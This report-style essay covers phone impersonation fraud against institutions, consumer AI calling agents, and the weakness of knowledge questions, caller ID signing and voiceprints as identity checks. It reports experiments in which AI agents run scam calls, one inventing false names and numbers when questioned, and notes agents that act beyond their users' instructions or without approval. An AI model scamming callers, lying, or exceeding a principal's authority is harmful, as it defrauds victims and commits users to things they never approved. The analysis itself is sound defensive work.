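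Crosetto has said publicly that the fraudsters falsified his voice, but he wasn't on the calls, and ANSA's *Moratti, Menarini, Beretta victims of Crosetto scam* (2025) reports the AI voice only as alleged. Moratti said in an interview quoted by L'Unione Sarda that "it all seemed absolutely true". Her impression is good evidence that the performance was convincing, but it doesn't help much in working out how the fraudsters produced it. Espansione TV's *Truffa del falso Crosetto sentiti imprenditori e staff* (2025) adds that callers also played a general and members of the minister's staff. The fraudsters had little need to clone these voices, because the people who answered presumably didn't know what the general or the staff sounded like.

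### Arup, 2024

The $25 million payment that Goldstein and Sattar mention came from Arup, a British engineering company. (Il Post's account wrongly calls the victim a financial institution.) In early 2024, a finance employee in Hong Kong received a message about a confidential transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee found it suspicious, but was then invited to a video conference where the chief financial officer and several colleagues appeared to be present. The employee then made 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

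The evidence that the voices in the Arup case were synthetic is about as strong as it can be without a trial. Hong Kong police described the participants as deepfakes, meaning video or audio that AI has made to imitate real people, and Arup confirmed in May 2024 that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. Police said that the fraudsters had prepared the conference beforehand and that the people on screen barely interacted with the employee, so the technology was cruder than a calling agent. An unexpected question to one of the supposed colleagues might have exposed the fraud, and the employee's call to head office would have exposed it if made before the transfers.

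That summer, a caller imitated the voice of Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and asked another executive to prepare money for a deal in China. Bloomberg reports that the call raised suspicions and the attempt failed. The executive reportedly asked which book Vigna had recently recommended, and the caller hung up.

### Help desks: MGM and Marks and Spencer

An impostor who persuades a technician to reset an employee's login often also gets a new phone registered to receive the login codes. The impostor can then sign in as the employee and look for accounts with broader permissions.

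In September 2023 the casino company MGM Resorts shut down much of its computer network after an intrusion. Guests couldn't use their room keys and slot machines stopped working. MGM told investors that the attack had cut its earnings by about $100 million. According to a popular account, the intrusion began with a ten-minute call to the help desk by someone who had found an MGM employee on LinkedIn. That claim comes from the attackers' side and was relayed by a group of malware researchers. MGM has not confirmed it. Caesars Entertainment, a rival attacked around the same time, told the US securities regulator that its intruders had used social engineering (tricking people rather than breaking software) on an outside IT support supplier.

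Marks and Spencer, the British retailer, stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks after a cyberattack in April 2025. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that July that the attackers had got in through "sophisticated impersonation" and that a third party was involved. Press reports described a phone call to the IT help desk, but Norman did not. Marks and Spencer estimated the loss of operating profit at about £300 million before insurance, and its insurers later paid £100 million. Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, has sued its help-desk supplier over similar password resets.

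Neither MGM nor Marks and Spencer has alleged that its attackers used a synthetic voice. Government agencies in the US, Britain, Canada and Australia described the general method in a joint advisory on Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young hackers whom the press has linked to both attacks. Its members phone help desks, pose as employees, and ask for password resets and new login devices. The technician has usually never spoken to the employee, so the caller needs the right details and a confident manner but doesn't have to imitate the employee's voice. The obvious check would be to call back the employee or their manager on the number in the staff directory, though neither company has published enough to show exactly which step its staff skipped.

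### What the official totals count

Public bodies publish far larger figures than these, and people often quote those larger figures as if they measured voice fraud. The table gives the public bodies' figures for 2024.

| Body | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, business email compromise | $2.77 billion | Complaints from victims who paid a false supplier, executive or similar, usually after an email |
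| FBI, government impersonation | $405 million | Complaints about people posing as officials to collect money |
| FTC, imposter scams | $2.95 billion | Consumers' reports of false officials, businesses, relatives, technicians and lovers |
| UK Finance, authorised push payment fraud | £450.7 million | Payments that bank customers made themselves after a deception |
| European Banking Authority and European Central Bank, payment fraud | €4.2 billion | All fraudulent payments that providers in the European Economic Area reported, including card fraud |

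The FBI and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, rely on reports from victims. Their figures overlap, because the FTC's database includes complaints made to the FBI's internet crime centre. The FTC's $2.95 billion figure for imposter scams also includes scams that involved no call, such as romance scams conducted entirely through written messages. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, uses its members' records. It finds that frauds that began by phone or text account for far fewer cases than those that began online, but more of the money.

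These categories depend on the story the victim believed or the way the money moved. None of them records whether a voice was synthetic, and victims often couldn't tell. A change in any of the totals is therefore not evidence that voice cloning has become more or less common.

The totals also leave out much of what happens when an impostor deceives an institution directly. The FTC counts identity theft separately from fraud. The Social Security payments that went to strangers' accounts involved no deceived customer. When an intrusion starts at a help desk and ends in ransomware, software that locks a company's files until it pays, the FBI classifies it as ransomware. The FBI's ransomware loss figure excludes lost business, and for 2023 it was $59.6 million, well below what MGM alone said it had lost that year.

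### The checks that failed

| Case | What the person who acted relied on | Check that was missing | Loss and recovery | Synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fideuram, 2026 | Messages, a familiar voice, forged documents | A call to the chief executive on his known number | €95 million sent; about €39.5 million missing | Alleged |
| Moratti, 2025 | Displayed number, the minister's voice | A call to the ministry's switchboard | Nearly €1 million sent; police froze it | Alleged, including by the minister |
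| Arup, 2024 | Faces and voices on a video call | A call to head office before paying | About $25 million; no recovery announced | Confirmed by police and company |
| MGM, 2023 | Reportedly, an employee's details | Probably a callback to the employee | About $100 million in earnings | Not alleged |
| Marks and Spencer, 2025 | Reportedly, an employee's details | Probably a callback to the employee | About £300 million before insurance; insurers paid £100 million | Not alleged |

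In the three payment cases, nobody reached the person supposedly behind the request through an independent channel before the money left, and the same is probably true of the two intrusions. A familiar-seeming voice misled people in three cases, and personal details apparently did so in two. Moratti also saw a false number on his display. At Fideuram, a second officer and signed documents added no protection, because the fraudsters had briefed the officer and supplied the documents.

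Human callers did much of this and could have done most of it. Williams notes that the Fideuram suspect shares a name with a man sentenced in the US in 2018 to 43 months in prison for helping a ring that posed as executives and talked employees into wiring money for "secret" takeovers. The shared name proves nothing about the suspect, but the older fraud used almost the same script with human callers. The Princeton researchers who got phone numbers moved in 2019 also used their own voices.

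A voice clone seems to matter most when the person who answers knows the person being imitated. Molesini knew the lawyer, and the Arup employee had doubted the first message before familiar faces appeared. A stranger's voice would probably have failed with both. An impostor who rings a help desk or a bank clerk gains little from a clone, unless the institution uses voice recognition software. Calling agents would change how many calls a gang can make, and none of the five cases is evidence about that.

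These five cases can't be used to estimate a rate, and the reasons they became public make them unrepresentative. MGM and Marks and Spencer are listed companies whose hotels and shops visibly stopped working. Fideuram kept its loss quiet for seven months, even when its chairman resigned, and a smaller bank without a famous name involved might have kept it quiet permanently. Most failed attempts never become public. Few people would have heard that EssilorLuxottica turned a caller away if Crosetto hadn't issued a public warning.

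The word "AI" also makes a fraud more newsworthy, and a victim may find it less embarrassing to have been fooled by a perfect copy of a voice than by a skilled impersonator, so the press probably overstates the share of synthetic voices among large frauds. Reports of small frauds may understate it, because a victim who never suspected a clone will report an ordinary caller. The Social Security auditors avoided both problems by sampling calls at random, and banks and help desks that record their calls could do the same.

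## AI agents as callers: impostors, delegates and agents that exceed their instructions

None of the five frauds above clearly involved software that held the conversation by itself. But ordinary customers can now buy such software for about the price of a phone contract, and institutions have begun to receive calls from it.

A thief's agent, a customer's authorised assistant and an assistant that has exceeded its instructions can sound the same to the clerk who answers. The clerk could tell them apart using the customer's instructions, the agent's transcript and any approval the customer gave on her phone, but does not see any of these.

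### What customers can buy

Google began with errands where a mistake does little harm. A feature of its US search engine phones local shops to ask what is in stock and whether there is a discount (Google, 2025). In September 2026 the company launched Call for Me, which holds whole conversations for owners of its newest Pixel phones. It can, for example, add a pizza to an order or move an appointment (Oberoi, 2026, *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like*). Gemini, Google's AI assistant, begins by telling whoever answers that it is an AI calling on someone's behalf. The user can read a live transcript and take over at any point. They have to step in to complete a payment or share health information, because Gemini is not allowed to do either (Chen, 2026, *Pixel 11 Owners Get Gemini Business Calling*). Call for Me rings only businesses so far, but Schenck (2026),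 in *Forget booking restaurant reservations*, found unreleased code that would let it ring friends and relatives, who could opt out.

On 12 November, Meta made calling available to all US users who pay $20 a month or more for its assistant, Muse. *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (Bell, 2026) mentions appointments, reservations and waiting on hold. *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) adds calls to insurers and cable companies, which hold accounts that a thief might want to change. Keverenge compares Muse with its rivals but doesn't mention a spoken disclosure that the caller is an AI, or any task that Muse leaves to the user.

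Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's SpaceX, may call individuals as well as businesses. Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms*, the customer contract, allow a customer to call only people who have agreed to hear from that customer. It is hard to see how a customer would meet this condition before calling a dentist for the first time. The terms forbid marketing, mass calls, impersonation and calls to emergency services. Every call announces that it comes from a virtual assistant, and customers may not switch the announcement off. By early December users also had to approve each call before it started, according to EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users* (2026).

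In November the technology creator Peter Yang posted a video of Grok Bot haggling over his Comcast internet bill. Hembree (2026) reports in *Grok Bot Can Now Make Phone Calls for You* that the call lasted about 25 minutes and that the bot turned down three offers of extra services. It stopped to get Yang's approval before accepting the final terms, and Yang says he now saves nearly $500 a year.

Other companies sell calling as an add-on to assistants that lack it. Anthropic's Claude, for example, can phone through an outside service called AgentPhone. AI Rudder's *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone Calls* (2026) announces a similar tool. It asks the user to approve a plan for each call and, after the call, quotes the lines that show what the other party agreed to. It introduces itself as a voice agent by default, but the user can change the introduction. A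 check stops it from posing as the FBI or the emergency services. The announcement mentions no check on whether the caller's name is the user's own.

| Product | Whom it may call | Does it say it is an AI? | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Call for Me | Businesses | Yes, at the start | Payments and health information |
| Meta's Muse | US businesses | Not mentioned in launch coverage | Nothing mentioned |
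| Grok Bot | US businesses, and individuals who have agreed | Yes, and the user can't turn it off | Approving each call |
| CALL-E | Errands such as restaurants and dry cleaners | By default, but the user can change it | Approving the plan for each call |

The products also differ in the number they display. Call for Me shows the customer's own number. Grok Bot at first used temporary numbers, and EconoTimes reports that it can now show a number the user has verified. A bank that recognises customers by their phone number won't recognise a genuine assistant calling from a temporary one, while an assistant that shows the customer's number passes that check even though the customer isn't on the line.

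A caller who claims to be software may also be a person. *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes internal Meta posts, seen by Reuters in September 2026, showing that contractors had quietly placed some of the calls that users had given to Muse. *Meta测试真人代Muse拨打电话，引发内部隐私争议* (IT之家, 2026) adds that some employees feared the contractors would receive sensitive information. One employee had asked Muse to negotiate a cable bill and found from the transcript that the human caller had made racist remarks. A Meta vice-president said that starting the test without proper disclosure was a mistake and that the company had withdrawn it for now. Muse's users had authorised a program, but strangers received their details, and the cable company couldn't have known this either.

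There is little evidence about how businesses react to calls from AI agents. Reuters' report, as IT之家 relays it, says some people don't want to take calls from a robot. Teng Ren, AI Rudder's chief executive, says that a restaurant host who notices an unnatural interruption hangs up, though Ren is selling a product meant to prevent this. Hembree guesses that a national company might welcome automated haggling and a local shop owner might not. Hanging up on every caller that admits to being an AI would be a poor policy for an institution, because it would give honest users a reason to choose agents that don't admit it.

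### What the law makes a machine caller admit

The European Union has the broadest disclosure duty. Since August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems that talk to people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The duty falls on the provider, so it covers a customer's assistant as well as a company's sales bot. It has had little effect on the products above because most of them serve only US users.

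US federal law mainly requires callers to get consent. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act bans artificial-voice calls to homes unless the person called has agreed beforehand or an exemption applies, as state attorneys general (2024) set out in comments to the FCC. A similar ban covers non-emergency calls to mobile phones and emergency lines. The FCC treats AI voices as artificial. A bank's switchboard is neither a home nor a mobile phone, so the Act does little to protect the bank's clerks, but a plumber who takes bookings on a mobile is probably protected. FCC rules also require artificial-voice messages to state who is responsible for the call, but not that the voice is AI. A 2024 FCC proposal would add that requirement, but it isn't binding.

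Some states go further, mostly to protect consumers from companies. Utah requires a business to disclose that it is using AI when a customer clearly asks, and Maine forbids businesses to use chatbots that might mislead a consumer into thinking they are human. California bans using bots that pose as human to make a sale or influence a vote, but only online. These laws give little help to a bank that needs to know when a customer's AI assistant is calling. In the US, then, whether an assistant tells a clerk that it is an AI depends mostly on its developer.

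A stricter duty to disclose would give clerks limited help, because an agent that says it is an AI calling for Ruth Hallam hasn't proved that she authorized it. A thief can ignore the duty, or benefit from obeying it, because the announcement explains why the voice isn't Hallam's. Clerks who are used to honest assistants introducing themselves may trust such a caller too much. They would also need a credential they can check, but so far the consumer products offer only speech.

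### When the agent goes further than asked

Hembree imagines a bot that is told to negotiate an internet bill and agrees to a two-year contract or an extra equipment charge. Grok Bot's terms make the customer responsible to the provider for such actions "whether or not" the customer intended or authorised them. The terms also tell customers to have a human review financial transactions and legal commitments first, and warn that approval controls may miss an unwanted action and can't reverse a completed one.

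Approval before a call gives the user limited protection, because the other party can change the subject after the user has approved the plan. Yang's bot paused at the end of the negotiation, which is a better time to check. CALL-E reports back after the call, when the user can complain but may not be able to cancel.

Some of the risk comes from what the agent can access. Under Grok Bot's terms, a user's bots may share one storage area for files, passwords and browser sessions, and customers must not treat the bots as isolated from each other. A bot sent to book a table might have access to details that another bot used at the bank. Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026) reports a complaint by Ido Hoorvitch, a security researcher at NewCore, that Grok Bot acts in the background without its user's approval.

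### Experiments on automated scam calls

Researchers have tested impostor agents since 2024, mostly with older models than today's. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a voice and a web browser, so it could talk to a victim and operate the victim's accounts during the same call. They tried five scams five times each, with someone playing a victim who believed everything. Nine of the 25 attempts (36 percent) succeeded.

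Successful calls lasted between 77 and 183 seconds and cost between 12 cents and $2.51 in model fees. The most expensive scam moved real money out of a Bank of America account. It worked once in five tries, so its time and cost come from a single call. In many of the scams, most failures came from misheard words, such as a password. Because the victim was gullible by design, the experiment tested whether the agent could carry out the scam but not whether it could persuade anyone.

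*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI agent could persuade people to give away sensitive information by phone. ("Vishing" is phishing by voice.) Each of 240 paid volunteers played a secretary at an invented company and took three calls from the AI system, ViKing, without knowing that the callers were machines. Two calls were harmless. In the other, placed at random among the three, the agent posed as a business partner, an IT technician or a personnel officer and asked for the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's Social Security number, all fictitious.

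ViKing got the information from 124 of the 240 volunteers (52 percent). The rate depended heavily on what the researchers had told people beforehand. Of the 60 they told only to be professional, 46 gave the information away (77 percent). They told another 60 that the company had already suffered phone attacks and that its staff had to protect its information, and 20 of them still gave it away (33 percent). The scam calls lasted 109 seconds on average and cost about 39 cents each, or between $0.50 and $1.16 per success at those rates.

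Among the 116 volunteers who didn't give up the information, 48 put the caller off, for example by offering to pass the call to a colleague or asking for an email. They could do this without recognising a machine or accusing anyone of lying. Questioning the agent was less useful because it made up answers, giving one volunteer a false name, job and email address, and another a false direct phone number.

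After learning the truth, 82 percent of the volunteers said they had recognised an AI at once or after a few exchanges. Some of this may be hindsight. If their accounts are accurate, many people suspected a machine and helped it anyway, so teaching staff to spot synthetic voices would not be enough. The voices have also improved. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners correctly sorted human from synthetic scam recordings only 37.5 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

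People may give up an invented password more readily than their own, and ViKing's volunteers were paid to play a helpful secretary, so rates in real calls could be well below 52 percent. The study also had no human callers for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the agent did better or worse than a practised fraudster would have.

In *ScamAgents*, Badhe (2025) ran 300 simulated scam conversations in text, 100 on each of three models. The victims were scripted programs that acted compliant, sceptical or cautious. The scam agent completed all its steps in roughly 69 percent of conversations with Meta's Llama 3, 60 percent with GPT-4 and 49 percent with Claude 3.7. These figures may be unreliable because Badhe describes 20 conversations for each combination of model and scam, so every percentage in the results should be a multiple of five, and almost none are.

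In a more informative comparison from the same study, five raters scored the persuasiveness of 50 of the agent's transcripts and 50 from real scam calls on a five-point scale. The agent averaged 3.6 and the human fraudsters 3.9.

None of these three experiments measured how often an agent posing as a customer can get a real institution to act. The Princeton researchers measured this for human callers in 2019, when they asked phone companies to move numbers. Repeating that test with agents instead of research assistants, and with the companies' consent, would reveal more about the risk to institutions than any of the three experiments.

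### Would cheap calls mean more fraud?

The usual argument that calling agents will increase fraud has this form:

1. Institutions' phone checks were already weak.
2. Abuse stayed limited because every false call took up a person's time.
3. Calling agents remove that limit.
4. So abuse will grow.

The first premise holds at the institutions that have been closely examined. Social Security staff failed to verify about a third of the callers who changed their bank details, and the phone companies granted 39 of 50 requests from simulated attackers. Banks haven't published comparable tests.

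The second premise is doubtful. Criminals already run whole call centres, often in poorer countries, as Figueiredo and colleagues note. Their labour is cheap, and they could probably afford to pay more for it. The 82 victims in the Social Security auditors' sample lost about $2,100 each on average, which would pay for many hours of work even at higher wages. If fraudsters made fewer such calls than they could have, something besides wages was probably holding them back. They need stolen personal details, and bank accounts that can receive the money and pass it on before someone freezes it. They also risk arrest.

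The calculation below shows how much the wage matters. Using an agent for a ten-minute call to a bank costs 50 cents for the voice layer at OpenAI's current price, plus perhaps 20 cents for the phone line and the reasoning model. The wages and success rates are assumptions, chosen only to show how the calculation works.

| Who makes the call | Cost per call | Cost per success if 1 call in 20 works | Cost per success if 1 in 1,000 works |
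|---|---|---|---|
| Calling agent | $0.70 | $14 | $700 |
| Person paid $4 an hour | $0.67 | $13 | $667 |
| Person paid $24 an hour | $4.00 | $80 | $4,000 |

On these figures, an agent costs about the same as a badly paid human. If a successful call gains $2,100, every caller in the table profits when one call in 20 works, and only the well-paid human loses money when one in 1,000 does. So an agent lets one person working alone make calls about as cheaply as an overseas call centre already could. If each attempt also used up a stolen record that cost $5, the last column would rise by $5,000 in every row and nobody would profit. When an institution's callbacks cut a thief's success rate from one in 20 to one in 1,000, each success costs the thief 50 times as much, whether a human or an agent makes the calls.

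Calling agents do remove other limits, since a gang that uses them needs no recruits who speak the right language and has no staff who might go to the police. But the third premise is only partly true so far. The consumer products restrict their users with paid accounts, approvals and bans on mass calling, although a fraudster can build an agent without these restrictions. Fang and colleagues and the ViKing team each needed only about 1,000 lines of code to build theirs. The agents also remain less capable than people in some conversations. According to the posts Reuters saw, 95 to 98 percent of calls by human contractors succeeded in Meta's tests in September, and calls by AI alone succeeded less often.

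An AI agent's ability to keep calling may matter more than the wages it saves. Waiting on hold is tedious for a person but little burden to an agent, and an agent that fails with one clerk can call again and get another. In the Princeton study, three in ten requests to US Mobile succeeded. If each call independently had that chance of success, at least one of five calls would succeed 83 percent of the time. An institution can make repeat calls less likely to succeed by recording failed checks on the account, where the next clerk can see them, and by locking phone changes after a few failures. The IRS kept such notes, but staff didn't always read them.

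The number of false calls will therefore probably rise, but it is much harder to predict how much losses will rise. Counts of failed checks per account would show an increase before fraud totals do, and most institutions could start keeping these counts now.

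## Personal details and phone numbers as proof

A clerk who can't tell whether Ruth Hallam, her assistant or a thief is calling usually relies on her personal details and phone number. But other people and other software can have those details and place calls from that number.

### Why knowledge questions fail

A knowledge question works only if the customer knows the answer and an impostor doesn't. Criminals have stolen and sold customer files for years, and people publish their own birthdays, schools and pets' names. NIST used to accept security questions that a customer had set up in advance, but later stopped accepting them. NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers* gives as one reason that the answers, such as a mother's maiden name, are often private but not secret. People also give the same answers to several organisations, so a thief who steals them from one can use them at the others.

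The IRS has seen how often impostors can pass identity checks, though on its website rather than by phone. Until May 2015, taxpayers could download their records from a service called Get Transcript by giving basic details and then answering questions based on their credit histories, such as the size of a mortgage payment. The IRS expected these questions, which are harder for a stranger to answer than a request for a birth date, to keep impostors out. Thieves with stolen data made about 200,000 attempts, and about half succeeded before the agency shut the service down. Later reviews raised the number of affected accounts to more than 700,000.

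Real customers, meanwhile, often fail security questions. In *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (2015), Bonneau and colleagues at Google studied millions of attempts by users to recover their accounts by answering a question they had set up themselves. About 40 percent of English-speaking users in the US couldn't recall the answer. The questions that were hardest to guess were also the hardest to remember, and only 9 percent of users could give their frequent-flyer number. The easy ones gave little protection, since a stranger with a single guess would have matched nearly 20 percent of English speakers' answers about their favourite food. In *It's No Secret* (2009), Schechter, Brush and Egelman found that acquaintances whom people would not trust with their email password could guess 17 percent of their answers, and that people forgot 20 percent of their own answers within six months.

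Both studies tested answers that people had chosen for websites, so the rates for a clerk's question about a recent payment could be quite different. But even a much lower failure rate among customers causes trouble, because nearly everyone who calls a bank is a real customer. Suppose 100,000 people call and 100 of them are impostors. If one customer in ten fails the questions and half the impostors pass, as they did at Get Transcript, clerks will see 9,990 customers and 50 impostors fail, or about 200 customers for every impostor. Clerks soon learn that a caller who gets an answer wrong is nearly always a customer who has forgotten it, and they start to help.

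That help can include hints, as the Princeton researchers found at the phone companies. Temoshok and colleagues require organisations that check identities online to take measures to stop unsuccessful applicants from working out which of their details were correct. Thieves use this kind of feedback to clean up stolen records, a practice known as data washing. A clerk who says "no, the other address" tells the thief which detail to correct before the next call, perhaps to a different bank.

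AI assistants make these questions weaker proof of identity even when everyone is honest. In *9 Pixel features for even easier phone calls* (2025), Google product manager Eccles describes Magic Cue, which can search a user's Gmail and text messages, with their permission, and bring up a useful detail in the phone app, such as an order number. Magic Cue gives the detail to the user, but a calling agent with the same access could read it to the clerk. A typical mailbox contains bills, receipts, bank alerts and delivery notices, which cover much of what a clerk might ask about. An agent can search all of it in seconds and doesn't forget, so it would probably pass more often than the customer it works for. A thief who had broken into the mailbox could answer the questions just as well.

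If Hallam sent the agent, passing the check does no harm in itself, but the clerk may then believe that Hallam is on the line and has agreed to whatever the agent asks for next.

### Spoofing and signed calls

The number on a clerk's screen comes from the caller's end of the call, and phone networks were built to pass it along without checking it. Callers can have good reasons to change it, such as making every outgoing call from an office show its main number. Criminals change it to show a number that their target trusts. In 2026 the San Antonio television station KSAT reported that members of Randolph-Brooks Federal Credit Union were getting calls that appeared to come from the credit union, and that some members gave the callers passwords or one-time codes. A thief can also call Hallam's bank and make her number appear on the clerk's screen.

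US phone companies try to detect false numbers with a system called STIR/SHAKEN, in which they attach a digital signature to calls. It works in four steps, set out in the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026):

1. The company that puts the call onto the internet-based phone network, normally the caller's own provider, decides how much it knows about the caller and about their right to use the number.
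2. It writes the number, its own name and one of three levels (A, B or C) into a short record and signs the record with a secret key. The company needs a certificate to do this, and can get one only with authorization from the system's administrator.
3. The signed record travels with the call through any other companies that carry it.
4. The company that serves the person being called uses a matching public key to check the signature. A valid one shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since.

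The levels describe the provider's knowledge of its own customer.

| Level | Does the provider know its customer? | Has it verified the customer's link to the number? | Typical call |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | A mobile customer calling from their own number |
| B | Yes | No | An office using one company's lines and another company's number |
| C | No | No | A call from abroad, signed where it enters the US network |

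Only level A amounts to a claim that the number isn't spoofed. Many honest calls can't qualify for level A, so level B or C doesn't mean that the number is spoofed.

Signatures often fail to arrive. The system works only on internet-based networks, and a call that crosses older equipment can lose its signature. When the FCC asked for comments on how well the system works, eight respondents blamed this older equipment and five blamed undeserved A levels, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*. TransNexus sells call-signing software and collects figures from hundreds of phone companies. According to its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), 54.8 percent of calls arrived signed, the highest share the company has recorded, up from 44.9 percent in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from January 2026* (2026).

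Large phone companies sign a much higher share of calls than small ones. TNS (2026), which sells call analysis to phone companies, found that about 85 percent of the traffic between the seven largest US carriers was signed in mid-2026, against about 20 percent for the rest. More than 1,900 providers took part in the call-signing system in 2025, according to STI-GA (2026), the body that governs it. The FCC's database of voice providers had 10,872 entries in April 2026, though companies that only resell another's service don't have to sign calls themselves.

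A bank can't treat a missing signature as a warning, since that would put nearly half of all calls under suspicion. It could treat level A as a good sign, but only 33.8 percent of the calls in TransNexus' August figures had it.

Level A is also less reliable than its definition suggests. The FCC cites an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half carried an A or a B. The combined figure makes the system look worse than it is, because a provider that gives a B hasn't vouched for the number. But TNS told the FCC that in the first half of 2025, smaller carriers gave an A to 57 percent of their calls from invalid numbers, and some of the largest carriers gave it to about 8 percent of theirs.

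The best-known case involved Lingo Telecom, which gave an A-level attestation to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that played a fake recording of President Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance that it was entitled to use the numbers. A bank clerk who accepts a birth date as proof of identity makes much the same mistake, but a phone company's mistake affects everyone who trusts its signature.

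Level A still carries some information. In TransNexus' August data, robocalls made up 1.6 percent of calls with an A and 7.8 percent of those with a C. But the ten companies whose signed calls included the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71 percent of the calls they signed. In May 2026 the FCC proposed stricter conditions for each level and closer vetting of the companies that place calls on the network. If every company followed the proposed rules, a bank could trust that a call came from Ruth Hallam's line, but it still wouldn't know who was speaking.

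### Stolen numbers

In SIM swapping, a thief persuades a phone company to move a victim's number to a SIM card that the thief controls. The network then links the number to the thief's phone. When the thief calls the bank, Hallam's number appears without any spoofing, and her phone company can properly sign the call at level A. The thief also receives her calls and text messages, including the bank's one-time codes and any callback to her mobile.

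The Princeton researchers also examined more than 140 websites that used phone-based checks, to see what a thief could do with a stolen number. At 17 of them, a thief who controlled the number could take over an account without a password. The websites may have changed their checks since the paper appeared in 2020, but the study shows why a number shouldn't be the only proof of identity, because one mistake at a phone company can defeat the checks at many other institutions.

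The FCC's pending rules on SIM changes also require phone companies to notify a customer before moving the number, and to offer every customer a free lock that blocks such changes. A notice sent to the old handset gives the real owner a chance to object, which asking the caller questions cannot do. Similar duties apply when a number moves to another phone company.

A bank doesn't have to wait for these rules. Temoshok and colleagues recommend checking whether a number has recently moved to a new user or device, and how long the phone account has existed without major changes. Customers who buy new phones often change SIM cards too, so a recent move doesn't prove theft. Hallam's claim in the opening example that she has changed phones would trigger the check whether or not it was true.

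### The right number without the customer

Google's Call for Me, which displays the user's own number, is a harder case because nobody is deceiving anyone. Keverenge reports that Google extended it from the Pixel 11 to the Pixel 10 in November. Suppose Hallam asks it to query a bank charge. The bank's system matches the number to her account, and the call's signature, if it arrives, can properly carry an A attestation. Hallam did request the call, but the bank is talking to Gemini.

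The table compares this call with others that could reach the same clerk.

| Who is calling | Number displayed | Signature the call qualifies for | Can they answer personal questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallam | Hers | A | Usually |
| Her assistant, doing what she asked | Hers | A | Yes, if it can search her mailbox |
| Her assistant, exceeding its instructions | Hers | A | Yes, if it can search her mailbox |
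| A relative using her unlocked phone | Hers | A | Often |
| A thief who has taken over her number | Hers | A | With stolen details |
| A thief spoofing her number | Hers | B, C or none, though some companies wrongly give an A | With stolen details |

A system that checks only the number and its signature can't tell the first five rows apart, but Hallam has authorized the request in only two of them. Personal questions wouldn't reliably separate those two from the other three either.

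The order of events makes this worse. A bank that recognises registered numbers can do so before anyone speaks, so the clerk may see a verified customer on the screen before hearing Gemini introduce itself. A more accurate screen would show that the number matches but that the caller's identity is unconfirmed. The clerk could then answer general questions, and ask for Hallam before discussing the account. The clerk would still have to check that the person who comes on the line is Hallam.

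Sending a code to her phone doesn't settle this either, because an assistant that can read her text messages could read the code aloud without her noticing. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* lets a code count as coming over a separate channel even if both channels end on the same device, but only if the device doesn't pass information between them without the user's participation. An assistant that copies the code into the call on its own breaks that condition, even though the code reached the right phone and came back correctly.

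### What the US identity guidelines allow

The current NIST guidelines, SP 800-63-4, cover people who use government systems over a network. They don't bind private banks, and NIST didn't write them for telephone conversations, but they are the most detailed official judgement of these methods. They distinguish requirements ("SHALL" and "SHALL NOT") from recommendations ("SHOULD") and permissions ("MAY").

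Temoshok and colleagues write that knowledge questions "SHALL NOT be used for identity verification", the step that links an applicant to the identity they claim. An organisation "MAY" still use them in its fraud management. A phone bank could apply the same distinction by letting a wrong answer prompt another check but never letting a right answer unlock the account. Until April 2025, Social Security's phone staff accepted right answers as proof of identity.

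NIST is less strict about codes sent by text message or voice call. It classes them as "restricted", and they are currently the only method in that category. An organisation may use them if it assesses and accepts the risk, warns its users, offers them at least one unrestricted alternative and plans for when NIST no longer allows such codes. It should also look for warning signs, such as a recent SIM change, before it sends one. NIST doesn't consider any code that a person types in or reads out to be resistant to phishing, because an impostor who obtains it can pass it on. The credit union's members who gave codes to false callers were exposed to this risk.

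The guidelines also count setting or changing the registered phone number as adding a new authenticator, so the clerk who changed Ruth Hallam's number in effect gave the caller a new way into the account.

NIST prohibits voice comparison for logging in: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." But in the volume on enrolment, Temoshok and colleagues still list voiceprints among the characteristics an organisation may compare when it first establishes who someone is.

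## The voice as proof

Many banks and government offices still treat a caller's voice as proof of identity, although NIST forbids using voice this way for logging in. A voice might help establish whether the caller is the enrolled customer, whether a machine produced the speech, and whether the speaker wants the requested action. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the other two, though advertisements for voice recognition tend to conflate them.

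Amazon's call-centre software scored voice match and spoofing risk separately until the company withdrew its voice checks in May 2026. Each institution set the match score a caller had to reach, between 0 and 100, according to AWS's *AuthenticationConfiguration*, part of the technical documentation from Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *VoiceSpoofingRisk* describes the other score, also out of 100, for the likelihood that the voice was fake. A good clone of Ruth Hallam's voice would match her closely and ought to score high for spoofing too. Neither score measures whether Hallam wants a new phone number on her account.

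| Who is speaking | Is it Hallam's voice? | Is the speech synthetic? | Does Hallam want the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallam | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hallam, coached by a fraudster | Yes | No | Only because she believes a false story |
| Her son, at her request | No | No | Yes |
| Her assistant, doing what she asked | No | Yes | Yes |
| Her assistant, exceeding its instructions | No | Yes | No |
| A thief using his own voice | No | No | No |
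| A thief using a clone | It sounds like hers | Yes | No |

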